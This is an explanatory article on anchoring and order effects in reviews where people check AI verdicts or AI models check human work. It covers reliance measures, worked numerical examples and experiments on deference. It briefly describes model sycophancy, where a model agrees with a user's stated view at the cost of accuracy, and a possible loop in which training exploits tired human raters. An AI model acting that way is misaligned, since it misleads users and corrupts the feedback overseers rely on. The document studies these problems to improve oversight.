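# Anchoring and order effects when humans and AI models review each other's work

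## Who reviews whom, and what anchoring means

People and AI models increasingly judge the same work, with a person checking what a model has marked or a model checking what a person has decided. Seeing the other's conclusion before judging the work tends to pull a reviewer towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The two reviews may then provide little more information than one. Order effects are changes in a judgement caused only by the sequence in which a reviewer sees the material.

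Suppose a model writes in a short answer that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics twice, in 1903 and 1911. Her 1911 prize was in chemistry, but a second model reviews the answer and marks it correct. A person then sees the mark beside the answer and clicks "confirm". If a company is collecting training data, the click becomes a label, and later models learn from it that the answer was good. If the mistake is in the plan of an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps), the click gives the agent permission to go ahead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes both uses. One click can serve both, since developers may also treat approvals as evidence that the agent did well. Anyone who reads the log afterwards will see two approvals of a false sentence but won't be able to tell whether the person looked anything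 up.

Each of those approvals is a verdict. A verdict is a reviewer's judgement of a piece of work, given as right or wrong, a score, or a preference between two options.

### Where verdicts pass between people and models

Much of the interest in such cases comes from scalable oversight, the study of methods that let people, often with AI help, judge the work of AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) give the usual framing, in which a weak but trustworthy judge evaluates a stronger system's output in a way that makes the system better aligned with human intentions when the evaluations are used as feedback. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean just covering many inputs.

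Researchers have proposed model critics that point out flaws, debates between models, and procedures that split a hard task into smaller ones. All of these still need human judgement somewhere. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current methods for splitting tasks assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, yet some subtasks are likely to stay hard enough that experts disagree about them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find such judgements at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to monitoring a system in use, and count biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

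People and models exchange verdicts most directly when people rate answers for training. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a typical task, in which a rater decides whether one sentence of a model's response is accurate. Their AI rater splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives an overall rating. A designer can combine that rating with one a person made alone, or show it to the person as assistance. Both arrangements use the same model and the same people, but only in the second does the person see the model's verdict before judging.

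Labelling is similar when a model drafts the labels and people correct them. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) identifies over-reliance on the machine as a risk of this kind of assisted annotation.

In other settings, a model's output determines what people look at. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that analyzes head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags under time pressure, and a senior radiologist may audit their decisions later. The regions without a highlight matter as much as the others, because leaving a region unflagged implies that it is clear.

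Models judge human work too. A teacher may see a report reading "AI content: 87%" before reading the essay, and *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) treats that figure as a possible anchor for the teacher's judgment of the essay. Language models are also entering peer review and editorial work, according to *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026). A person can also anchor a model by pasting a view they have already reached into a prompt (the text a model works from) and asking for a second opinion.

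Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that the Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on these systems.

### The outline of a review process

These settings differ a good deal in stakes and speed, but a designer can lay most of them out in the same steps:

1. Someone selects the items and decides what each reviewer will see with them: the work alone, supporting evidence, another reviewer's verdict, a confidence figure.
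2. The first reviewer records a verdict.
3. The second reviewer judges the same item, with or without the first verdict in view.
4. If the two agree, the verdict stands. If they disagree, an adjudicator, who may be a person or a model, settles the case.
5. The final verdict goes into use as a training label, a grade, a diagnosis or a permission.
6. Someone checks the reviewers themselves. One way is to plant seeded errors, which are known mistakes, among the items and count how many the reviewers catch.

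Real processes often leave steps out. A coding agent that stops to ask for approval has no adjudicator, and usually nobody is planting errors.

A process is model-first if the person sees the model's verdict before judging, as in the Curie case, and human-first if the person records a verdict before seeing the model's. A review is blind if the reviewer does not know any other reviewer's verdict. In a human-first process, only the person's review is blind if the software copies the person's recorded verdict into the model's prompt.

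A reviewer who sees another's verdict may accept it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). A process that reduces over-reliance by making people suspicious of everything the model produces may increase under-reliance.

### Five effects on one item

The idea of anchoring comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and that they typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different estimates. In their best-known demonstration, they asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was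 higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 per cent for groups that started from 10 and 45 per cent for groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The wheel's number is random and carries no information about the United Nations, so estimates should not move towards it at all. A model's verdict, by contrast, usually carries some information, and a person who knows nothing about Nobel Prizes ought to move some way towards the verdict of a model that is generally right about them. Anchoring in a review therefore means that a value or verdict seen earlier pulls a judgement towards it by more than the information in it justifies. Suppose a reviewer working alone would spot the wrong prize and give the Curie answer 4 out of 10. With the model's score of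 9 on the screen, the same reviewer spots the same error but gives 7, even though the 9 offered no reason to think the error any less serious.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) traces the term to research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two errors. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the reviewer sees the mark "correct" and confirms it without looking up the 1911 prize. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a tool that highlights doubtful sentences does not highlight the Curie sentence and the reviewer passes over it.

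Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can occur without a machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) contrasts it with automation bias in medicine. A clinician with confirmation bias gives too much weight to findings that fit the presumed diagnosis and ignores those that refute it, while one with automation bias stops searching. Suppose a reviewer looks Curie up, already fairly sure that the answer is right. The page confirms that she won a Nobel Prize in 1911, and the reviewer counts the matching year as support but overlooks the word "chemistry". The reviewer's belief may have come from a half-remembered school lesson or from the model's mark. If it came from the mark, the reviewer's own research ends up supporting the model's error.

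Sycophancy runs in the opposite direction, from person to model. It is a model's tendency to agree with a view the user has stated, at the cost of accuracy. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, describe it as telling users what they want to hear, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists it among the known biases of models that act as judges. In the Curie example, the reviewer tells the model that the answer looks right and asks whether it agrees. A model that marks the sentence wrong when asked neutrally now marks it right. As with anchoring, such a change is not always a fault. The model should give weight to a reliable source if the person supplies one, but it should not change its verdict because of an opinion alone.

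An order effect is a change in a verdict caused only by the order in which the same material is seen. Tversky and Kahneman's paper also has a pure case of this. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and its median estimate was 2,250. Another saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Nobody had supplied a starting value, and Tversky and Kahneman attribute the gap to students multiplying the first few numbers and adjusting too little from there. In a review, the Curie answer might get a harsher verdict after a run of excellent answers than after poor ones. A model choosing between two versions of it might favour whichever comes first, an order effect called position bias.

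Anchoring and order effects overlap. Model-first and human-first review present the same material in two orders. If a person's verdict differs between them, that difference is an order effect, and anchoring is one likely cause. The other distinctions matter more to a designer, because a change that removes one effect can leave the others in place. Hiding the model's score removes an anchor but doesn't change a reviewer's prior belief about Curie, and shuffling the items doesn't remove the influence of an opinion typed into a prompt.

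### Why a copied error defeats the second review

A second review can correct only the items that the first reviewer got wrong. If the person checking the Curie answer works from separate knowledge, there is a fair chance that their verdict will differ from the model's, and the disagreement sends the item to the adjudicator. If they copy the model's verdict, the item never reaches the adjudicator. Copying does no harm on items that the model got right, so the process can look healthy for a long time.

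Tversky and Kahneman gave the general reason. Several sources of a given quality allow a better prediction when they are independent than when they repeat one another, yet people feel more confident when their sources agree, and sources that repeat one another agree most often. Two matching approvals are therefore most reassuring when one repeats the other, even though they may then be the weakest evidence that the work is good. Similarly, Shi and colleagues say that combining people and models helps only if their errors differ and there is some way to exploit the difference. They warn that if assistance leads people to reproduce a model's errors, feedback that people have reviewed may still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour.

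When a model is right far more often than the person reviewing its work, deferring to the model can give higher average accuracy on today's items than independent judgment, which adds human mistakes. This is a serious objection to asking reviewers for independence. But a person who always defers is no longer checking anything, so the process is only as accurate as the model alone, with a salary to pay as well. Recchia and colleagues consider a more sensible policy, in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and defer when they do not. They argue that this too stops being meaningful oversight as models become more capable. The questions that most need a check are then the ones on which the person has nothing to go by except the model.

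Blind review prevents reviewers from copying each other, but it does not guarantee that their judgments are independent. A person who searches the web and a model trained on it may both have relied on the same mistaken page, and errors from shared sources need a separate remedy.

When developers train on approvals, the damage may also compound. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve fluent plans quickly, developers count the approvals as success, and training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The human rater becomes, in their words, "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They infer this risk from how developers train such systems and have not measured it.

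### Why people and models give way for different reasons

People defer partly because they think the other reviewer knows better. Recchia and colleagues expect inappropriate deference to grow when evaluators believe that a system knows more than they do. The other main reason is that checking takes effort. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who wrote earlier that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Jain and colleagues point out that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off. Checking the Curie sentence, for example, takes a few minutes, and the model's mark will usually be right.

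A language model is swayed for different reasons. It computes its verdict from everything in its input, so a person's opinion in the prompt helps shape that verdict whether or not anyone offered it as evidence. Developers also train these models partly on human approval, which can reward agreement.

Because of this difference, the two directions need different experiments. An engineer can delete the person's opinion from the prompt, run the same model again in a fresh session, and compare the two verdicts on the same item. A radiologist cannot unsee a highlighted region, so a fair comparison for people needs separate groups of reviewers, separate sets of scans, or a verdict recorded before the highlight appeared.

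## How to measure one reviewer's influence on another

To measure how much a person's verdict influences a model's, or the reverse, an evaluator has to find out what the second reviewer would have concluded without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

### Comparing blind verdicts with exposed ones

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose items with known correct answers and collect blind verdicts on them.
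2. Collect verdicts on the same or comparable items with the other reviewer's verdict on view.
3. Make the verdict on view right for some items and wrong for others.
4. Compare the blind and exposed verdicts, keeping the items with a right verdict on view apart from those with a wrong one.

The last step matters because following the verdict shown makes a reviewer more accurate when that verdict is right and less accurate when it is wrong. An average over all items can therefore show almost no change even if the influence is strong.

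Most researchers collect both verdicts from the same person, moments apart. The person records a verdict, sees the advice and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this kind of stepwise method. The method shows each individual change of mind, but it measures influence in a human-first process, and people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see the advice first.

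In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate shown. The gap makes participants less likely to remember their first answers, but it also adds noise, since an expert may say 40 per cent the first time and 50 the second without any advice. A control group that judges the items twice without advice would show how much of the change is noise.

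Evaluators can also randomly assign reviewers to a blind group or a model-first group. This design comes closest to a real model-first process, but it measures only differences between groups and can't show which individual verdicts changed. A model reviewer can judge every item in both conditions, but the evaluator should repeat each run because the model's output may vary.

The wrong verdicts shown to reviewers can be real or planted. Rosbach and colleagues used a working detection model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Planting errors lets the evaluator choose how many there are, but it lowers the model's accuracy in the test, and the evaluator must decide what to tell reviewers about that. In both cases, precision is limited more by the number of wrong verdicts than by the total number of items. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 wrong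 verdicts, the standard error of the catch rate is 4 percentage points, but if they catch 8 of 10, it is about 13.

### Weight of advice for scores

For scores and other numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a reviewer scores an answer 40 out of 100, sees that a model gave it 60, and settles on 50. The weight given to the model's score is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer did not move, and 1 means the reviewer adopted the model's score. A negative weight means the reviewer moved away from the model's score, and a weight above 1 means the reviewer went past it.

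The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can become extreme when the two are close. A reviewer who starts at 58, sees 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 2. Analysts often exclude cases with small gaps and cut the remaining values off at 0 and 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size of the effect. They used a variant that divides the distance moved from the first estimate by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice, so the result always stays between 0 and 1. This variant ignores direction. If the reviewer in the first example had moved away from the model, from 40 down to 30, it would give 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks like a modest pull towards the model, whereas the original formula would give −0.5.

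Another option is a regression that predicts final estimates from first estimates and advice. The choice of method can change the result a good deal. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports regression weights of 0.55 for both a personal AI's forecasts and a human expert's. For the same kind of round, it reports an average weight of advice of only 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert, after removing cases with small gaps between the first estimate and the advice and cutting off extreme values. One reason the figures can differ is that an ordinary regression gives large gaps more influence than small ones. An evaluator comparing two review processes should use the same method and exclusions for both.

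Advice can also affect a reviewer without changing the score. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, treat a shift in confidence as a second way of using advice. A reviewer who sees that the model roughly agrees may keep the same score and stop checking, so confidence is worth recording alongside each score.

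A weight of advice does not reveal by itself whether the reviewer moved too far. If both parties' errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weight depends on how large those errors typically are:

best weight on advice = (reviewer's error)² / [(reviewer's error)² + (model's error)²]

Here "error" means the standard deviation of each party's errors. If the two errors are equal, the best weight for the model's estimate is 0.5. If the reviewer is typically off by 20 points and the model by 10, the best weight is 400 / 500 = 0.8, and a reviewer who moves only halfway towards the model's estimate is making too little use of it. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and called this anchoring. But they note that a weight of 50 per cent is generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice, so their figure establishes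 that the AI influenced the experts, but not whether it influenced them too much.

### Switches between right and wrong

When a verdict can only be "right" or "wrong", a reviewer can't move partway toward the model's verdict, so the evaluator counts changed verdicts. A helpful switch is a change from an incorrect verdict to the model's correct one, and a harmful switch is a change from a correct verdict to the model's incorrect one.

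Schemmer and colleagues built the most widely used pair of measures on these counts. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas, which in words are:

- relative AI reliance = helpful switches / items on which the reviewer was wrong at first and the model was right
- relative self-reliance = right first verdicts kept / items on which the reviewer was right at first and the model was wrong

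Subtracting each from 1 gives the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, respectively. Both use only items on which the two parties initially disagreed, because nobody can infer reliance when the person's first verdict already matched the advice (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Verdicts that match the model's / all verdicts | Whether the reviewer would have agreed anyway, and whether the model was right |
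| Reviewer accuracy | Right verdicts / all verdicts | Whether the remaining mistakes are copies of the model's |
| Switch rate | Changes to the model's verdict / first disagreements | Whether the changes helped |
| Over-reliance rate | Harmful switches / items with the reviewer right at first and the model wrong | Right advice that the reviewer rejected |
| Under-reliance rate | Helpful switches not made / items with the reviewer wrong at first and the model right | Wrong advice that the reviewer accepted |
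| Weight of advice | Movement / distance to the advice | How much weight the advice deserved, and changes in confidence |

Published rates are hard to compare because researchers use the same names for different calculations. Some count a final verdict as over-reliance whenever it matches wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. By that definition, a reviewer can appear to over-rely on a verdict they never saw. Raees and Papangelis found that plain decision accuracy was the most common measure in the 22 studies they reviewed, appearing in 16 of them. The next example shows why accuracy is a poor guide to whether a check works.

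### A worked example with 1,000 items

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A model judges 1,000 items as right or wrong and is correct on 900. A person reviewing the same items blind is correct 80 per cent of the time, and the person's errors are independent of the model's. The items then divide as follows:

- both are right on 900 × 0.8 = 720 items
- the model is right and the person wrong on 900 × 0.2 = 180
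- the model is wrong and the person right on 100 × 0.8 = 80
- both are wrong on 100 × 0.2 = 20

With only two possible verdicts, reviewers who are both wrong about an item give the same verdict. The reviewers therefore agree on 740 items and disagree on 260. The model is wrong on 80 of those 260 items, and a good adjudicator could correct these 80 of its 100 errors.

Now suppose the process becomes model-first, and the person adopts the model's verdict in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, whichever of them is right. The person gains 90 correct verdicts from the 180 cases where the model is right and loses 40 from the 80 where the person would have been right. Their total rises from 800 correct verdicts to 850.

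| | Blind | Gives way in half of disagreements | Gives way in all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 87% | 100% |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Model errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Model errors confirmed, out of 100 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct model verdicts challenged | 180 | 90 | 0 |

Agreement and accuracy both rise as the reviewer becomes a worse check on the model. A manager who watched only those two figures would conclude that showing the reviewer the model's verdict had helped, and would be most satisfied with a reviewer who caught none of the model's errors. The reviewer does become more accurate, but the gain comes from correct verdicts the model had already provided.

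The model-first arrangement saves work by sending the adjudicator 130 items instead of 260, but the model is wrong on about 31 per cent of the items in both cases. The designer could have achieved the same result by keeping the review blind and randomly discarding half of the disagreements.

Splitting the items by whether the model was right shows the harm its verdict can do. Seeing the verdict raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent where the model is right, but lowers it from 80 to 40 per cent where the model is wrong. An evaluator can get these four figures by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups, only one of which sees the model's verdict. The reviewers in that group don't need to give a verdict of their own first.

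The example also shows how much the rate of harmful switches depends on the denominator. The 40 harmful switches are 50 per cent of the 80 items on which a harmful switch was possible, 15 per cent of all 260 disagreements (the denominator Raees and Papangelis give for over-reliance), and 4 per cent of all 1,000 items. Rosbach and colleagues reported harmful switches in about 7 per cent of all AI-aided assessments, so the rate must have been higher among the assessments where such a switch was possible.

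Blind review catches fewer errors if the person and the model tend to make the same ones. Suppose the person is still right on 800 items overall but on only 50 of the model's 100 errors. The two would then disagree on 200 items, and blind review would catch at most 50 of the model's errors.

### When giving way is the right decision

A reviewer in the example who learns that the model disagrees has good reason to reconsider. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is right, given a blind disagreement:

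(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

This is the same as counting 180 of the 260 disagreements. A reviewer who knew only the two accuracy rates would be right most often by giving way every time, so a high rate of giving way does not by itself indicate bias.

Reviewers are usually surer of some answers than others, so an evaluator can apply the rule to a single item by replacing the 80 per cent with the reviewer's confidence in their own verdict on that item. A reviewer who is guessing, at 50 per cent, should put the chance that the model is right at 90 per cent. One who is 95 per cent sure should put it at (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 32 per cent. The two verdicts are equally likely to be right when the reviewer's confidence equals the model's accuracy. Someone who has just read that Marie Curie's 1911 prize was in chemistry is well above 90 per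 cent sure and should mark the answer wrong whatever the model's verdict. Following the model in that case would be over-reliance under any sensible definition. The rule assumes that the reviewer's confidence is accurate, which an evaluator should check against the blind results.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, develop this kind of benchmark into a full method. They start from a contradiction that also appears in the invented example. The reviewer who gives way half the time scores 85 per cent, better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that the reviewer relies on the model too little. But the reviewer also accepts 40 wrong verdicts, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

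Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the model from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's answer when it differs from the person's own, and compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They split the shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items.

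In the example, suppose the items contain enough information for an ideal reviewer to tell which party is right in every disagreement. That reviewer would follow the model in 180 of the 260 disagreements and get 980 items right. An ideal reviewer limited to following the model in 130 disagreements would follow it only where it is right, and would get 720 + 130 + 80 = 930. The actual reviewer also follows the model in 130 but gets only 850. Reliance loss is 50 items (980 − 930) and discrimination loss is 80 (930 − 850). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the ideal reviewer's advantage over the better party working alone, which is 980 − 900 = 80. The ideal reviewer limited to 130 would have the same 87 per cent agreement rate as the actual one but would catch all 80 of the model's errors in the disagreements.

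The remedy depends on whether reviewers follow the model too often or follow it on the wrong items. Telling them to trust the model less changes how often they follow it but doesn't help them pick the right items. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. They found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

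Their method scores final decisions, so it suits a process in which the reviewer's verdict stands. When an adjudicator settles disagreements, the number of model errors that reach the adjudicator matters more. A reviewer can increase that number by disagreeing with the model even when the model is more likely to be right.

A Bayesian benchmark also requires reviewers to know how accurate the advice is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, note that when people do not know this, there is no single correct amount of updating without further assumptions about what they believe. They had 377 people in the United States estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. About half received details of the AI's accuracy. In both groups, people barely changed their estimates when the advice confirmed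 an already extreme belief and changed them most when it contradicted one. An average measure of influence therefore depends on reviewers' starting beliefs, so the same reviewers can appear much more easily influenced on one set of items than on another.

### Is following a model's advice anchoring bias?

An experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) led to a dispute on this point. The researchers asked 47 online workers to predict from a student's record whether the student would pass a class. In 15 practice trials, participants made a prediction, then saw the correct answer and a model's prediction. The researchers told them that the model was 85 per cent accurate and chose the practice trials to match. In the 36 test trials, participants saw the model's prediction from the start. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, and the predictions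 shown in the test trials were right only 58 per cent of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues gave participants 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per trial, expecting that extra time would help them adjust away from the model's answer. On the eight reversed trials, participants disagreed with the model 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The researchers concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

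Their measure of anchoring was the rate of agreement with the model. They justified it with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

odds of a verdict = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the model's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

When all three exponents equal 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Anchoring corresponds to a β above 1, meaning the person gives the model's prediction more weight than it deserves. Other things being equal, a higher β produces more agreement.

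Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that agreement of this kind is not evidence of bias. Participants had been told that the model was 85 per cent accurate, and their practice confirmed this, so it was reasonable to treat its prediction as strong evidence. The researchers had misled them about how strong it was. To avoid being influenced by the model's wrong answers, participants would have had to ignore it completely. Collins adds that a disagreement rate does not show whether someone starts from the model's answer and adjusts, or defers to it unless they see a clear reason not to.

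The formula supports the objection, because agreement depends both on β and on how accurate the person believes the model to be, and the experiment did not measure that belief. For a person who believes the researchers' figure of 85 per cent, the odds that a prediction is right are 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. If the model is really 60 per cent accurate, the correct odds are only 1.5 to 1. An analyst who used the true 60 per cent figure would therefore estimate a β of about 4.3 for a perfectly Bayesian participant who had believed the researchers.

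The second experiment is a better test because it included a blind group. Rastogi and colleagues assigned 479 workers to judge students either alone or in one of four arrangements that showed them a model's prediction. They again told the workers that the model was 85 per cent accurate, although it was right on about 60 per cent of the test trials. On the trials where the model was wrong and had low confidence, seeing its prediction lowered accuracy from 61.8 per cent in the blind group to 37.5 per cent in a group given the same 25 seconds.

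Whether that influence was excessive depends on which figure for the model's accuracy goes into Bayes' rule. People working alone were right on 61.9 per cent of all trials. If their errors and the model's were independent, a model that was 85 per cent accurate, as the researchers had told them, would be right in about 78 per cent of disagreements. At its true accuracy of 60 per cent, it would be right in about 48 per cent. The fall from 61.8 to 37.5 per cent means that people deferred to the model, on balance, in roughly two-fifths of the cases where they would have been right alone. That is hardly excessive for people who had been told the model was 85 per cent accurate. The 48 per cent figure also helps to explain why overall accuracy was about 61 to 62 per cent with or without the model. Collins notes that conditions that made people less likely to follow the model's wrong predictions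 also made them less likely to follow its right ones.

The finding about time is also weaker than it first appears, because the confidence interval for the effect only just excludes zero and the first experiment had no blind group to show how people would have judged the eight reversed trials alone. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no effect of time on anchoring in four studies with 898 participants. They used more or less random numbers as anchors, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from extra time when reviewers have evidence to examine, but it does make insufficient adjustment a less convincing explanation for any such benefit.

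Collins argues that people usually give useful anchors too little weight. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Too little deference could explain this result, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that deferring on the wrong items could also explain it. Collins's argument also concerns the accuracy of final decisions, not how many model errors a reviewer catches.

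The objection also does not rule out anchoring when people see a model's verdict. In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019, *Advice taking under uncertainty*) presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but those numbers still shifted their final judgements. Describing the adviser as a computer rather than a person made no difference. Collins's argument does not apply to the shift caused by arbitrary numbers, because such numbers deserve no weight.

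### A design that separates bias from deference

An experiment that answered the objection would still compare blind and exposed verdicts, but it would also tell reviewers the model's true accuracy on the test items, counting any planted errors, and pay them for correct verdicts. Different groups would see models of different accuracy, such as 60, 75 and 90 per cent. If reviewers defer sensibly, they should defer more often when the stated accuracy is higher. If they defer equally often at 60 and 90 per cent, they are not responding to the quality of the advice.

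One further group would see verdicts that they know were chosen by coin toss. Such verdicts deserve no weight, so any pull towards them is anchoring. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time when they see no verdict, 75 per cent when they see a wrong verdict from the coin toss, and 40 per cent when they see a wrong verdict from a model described as 90 per cent accurate. Most of the 40-point drop with the model probably comes from believing it. Hiding the verdict would remove both effects, whereas a warning about anchoring would address only the smaller one.

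The evaluator also needs each reviewer's confidence in their blind verdict. A switch to the model's verdict counts as excessive if that confidence was higher than the model's accuracy, and a refusal to switch counts as insufficient deference if the confidence was lower. In a model-first process, asking for a blind verdict would change the process under study, so the evaluator must estimate confidence from a separate group that judges the same items blind. Because this estimate is an average, it will misclassify some switches by reviewers who knew more or less about an item than the group did.

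## How a model's verdict sways human reviewers

People who check a model's work usually know that it is often right and have some time to look things up. Recchia and colleagues recreated those conditions with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. An expert wrote the Lojban questions, and the researchers adapted the rest so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the exact wording.

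For each question, participants first gave the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching online without generative AI and gave final probabilities. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

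GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75 per cent. Participants' final answers were 74 per cent correct without extra questions and 73 per cent correct with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying every GPT-4 answer would have matched its score and avoided about 16 hours of research.

### How research can raise confidence in a wrong answer

By the end, the participants had moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But their confidence in its answer kept rising as they did their research, even on the 12 questions it got wrong.

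A reviewer who reasons correctly will also grow more confident in some wrong answers. Suppose an answer rests on five factual claims, which are all true if the answer is right and include one false claim if it is wrong. A reviewer who starts out 75 per cent confident checks three claims at random and finds them true. A wrong answer would pass this test 40 per cent of the time, so by Bayes' rule the reviewer's confidence should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4), or 88 per cent, even if the answer is wrong.

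On average, though, a good check lowers confidence in wrong answers. In the other 60 per cent of cases, the reviewer finds the false claim and their confidence drops to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75 per cent to about 35 per cent. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence as the logarithm of the odds. Similarly, that average cannot rise for wrong answers if people judge correctly how likely their research is to expose an error, but in the experiment it did. Trust in a generally accurate model does not explain the rise, because participants had already revised their probabilities in response to GPT-4's answer before they began their research. They seem to have overestimated how thoroughly the research tested that answer.

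The participants' notes suggest how this happened. "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer", one wrote about a hearsay question that GPT-4 had got wrong. Participants often counted the absence of a contradiction as support. But they were laypeople working in specialist fields, and a reader who can't recognise a false claim about hearsay will pass over it and count the true claims around it. In the example above, such a reviewer would reach 88 per cent on every wrong answer. GPT-4's own questions were only moderately useful for finding its mistakes. On the 12 wrong answers, experts judged 39 per cent of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct option.

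Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. But everyone who did the research had already seen GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show whether the answer biased their search or the search was too hard for anyone without training. Twelve wrong answers are also a small sample.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recorded which evidence people chose to gather. They asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an experimental drug. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, each with an AI label of high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated ones recovered whatever the label. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians,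 the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
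| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

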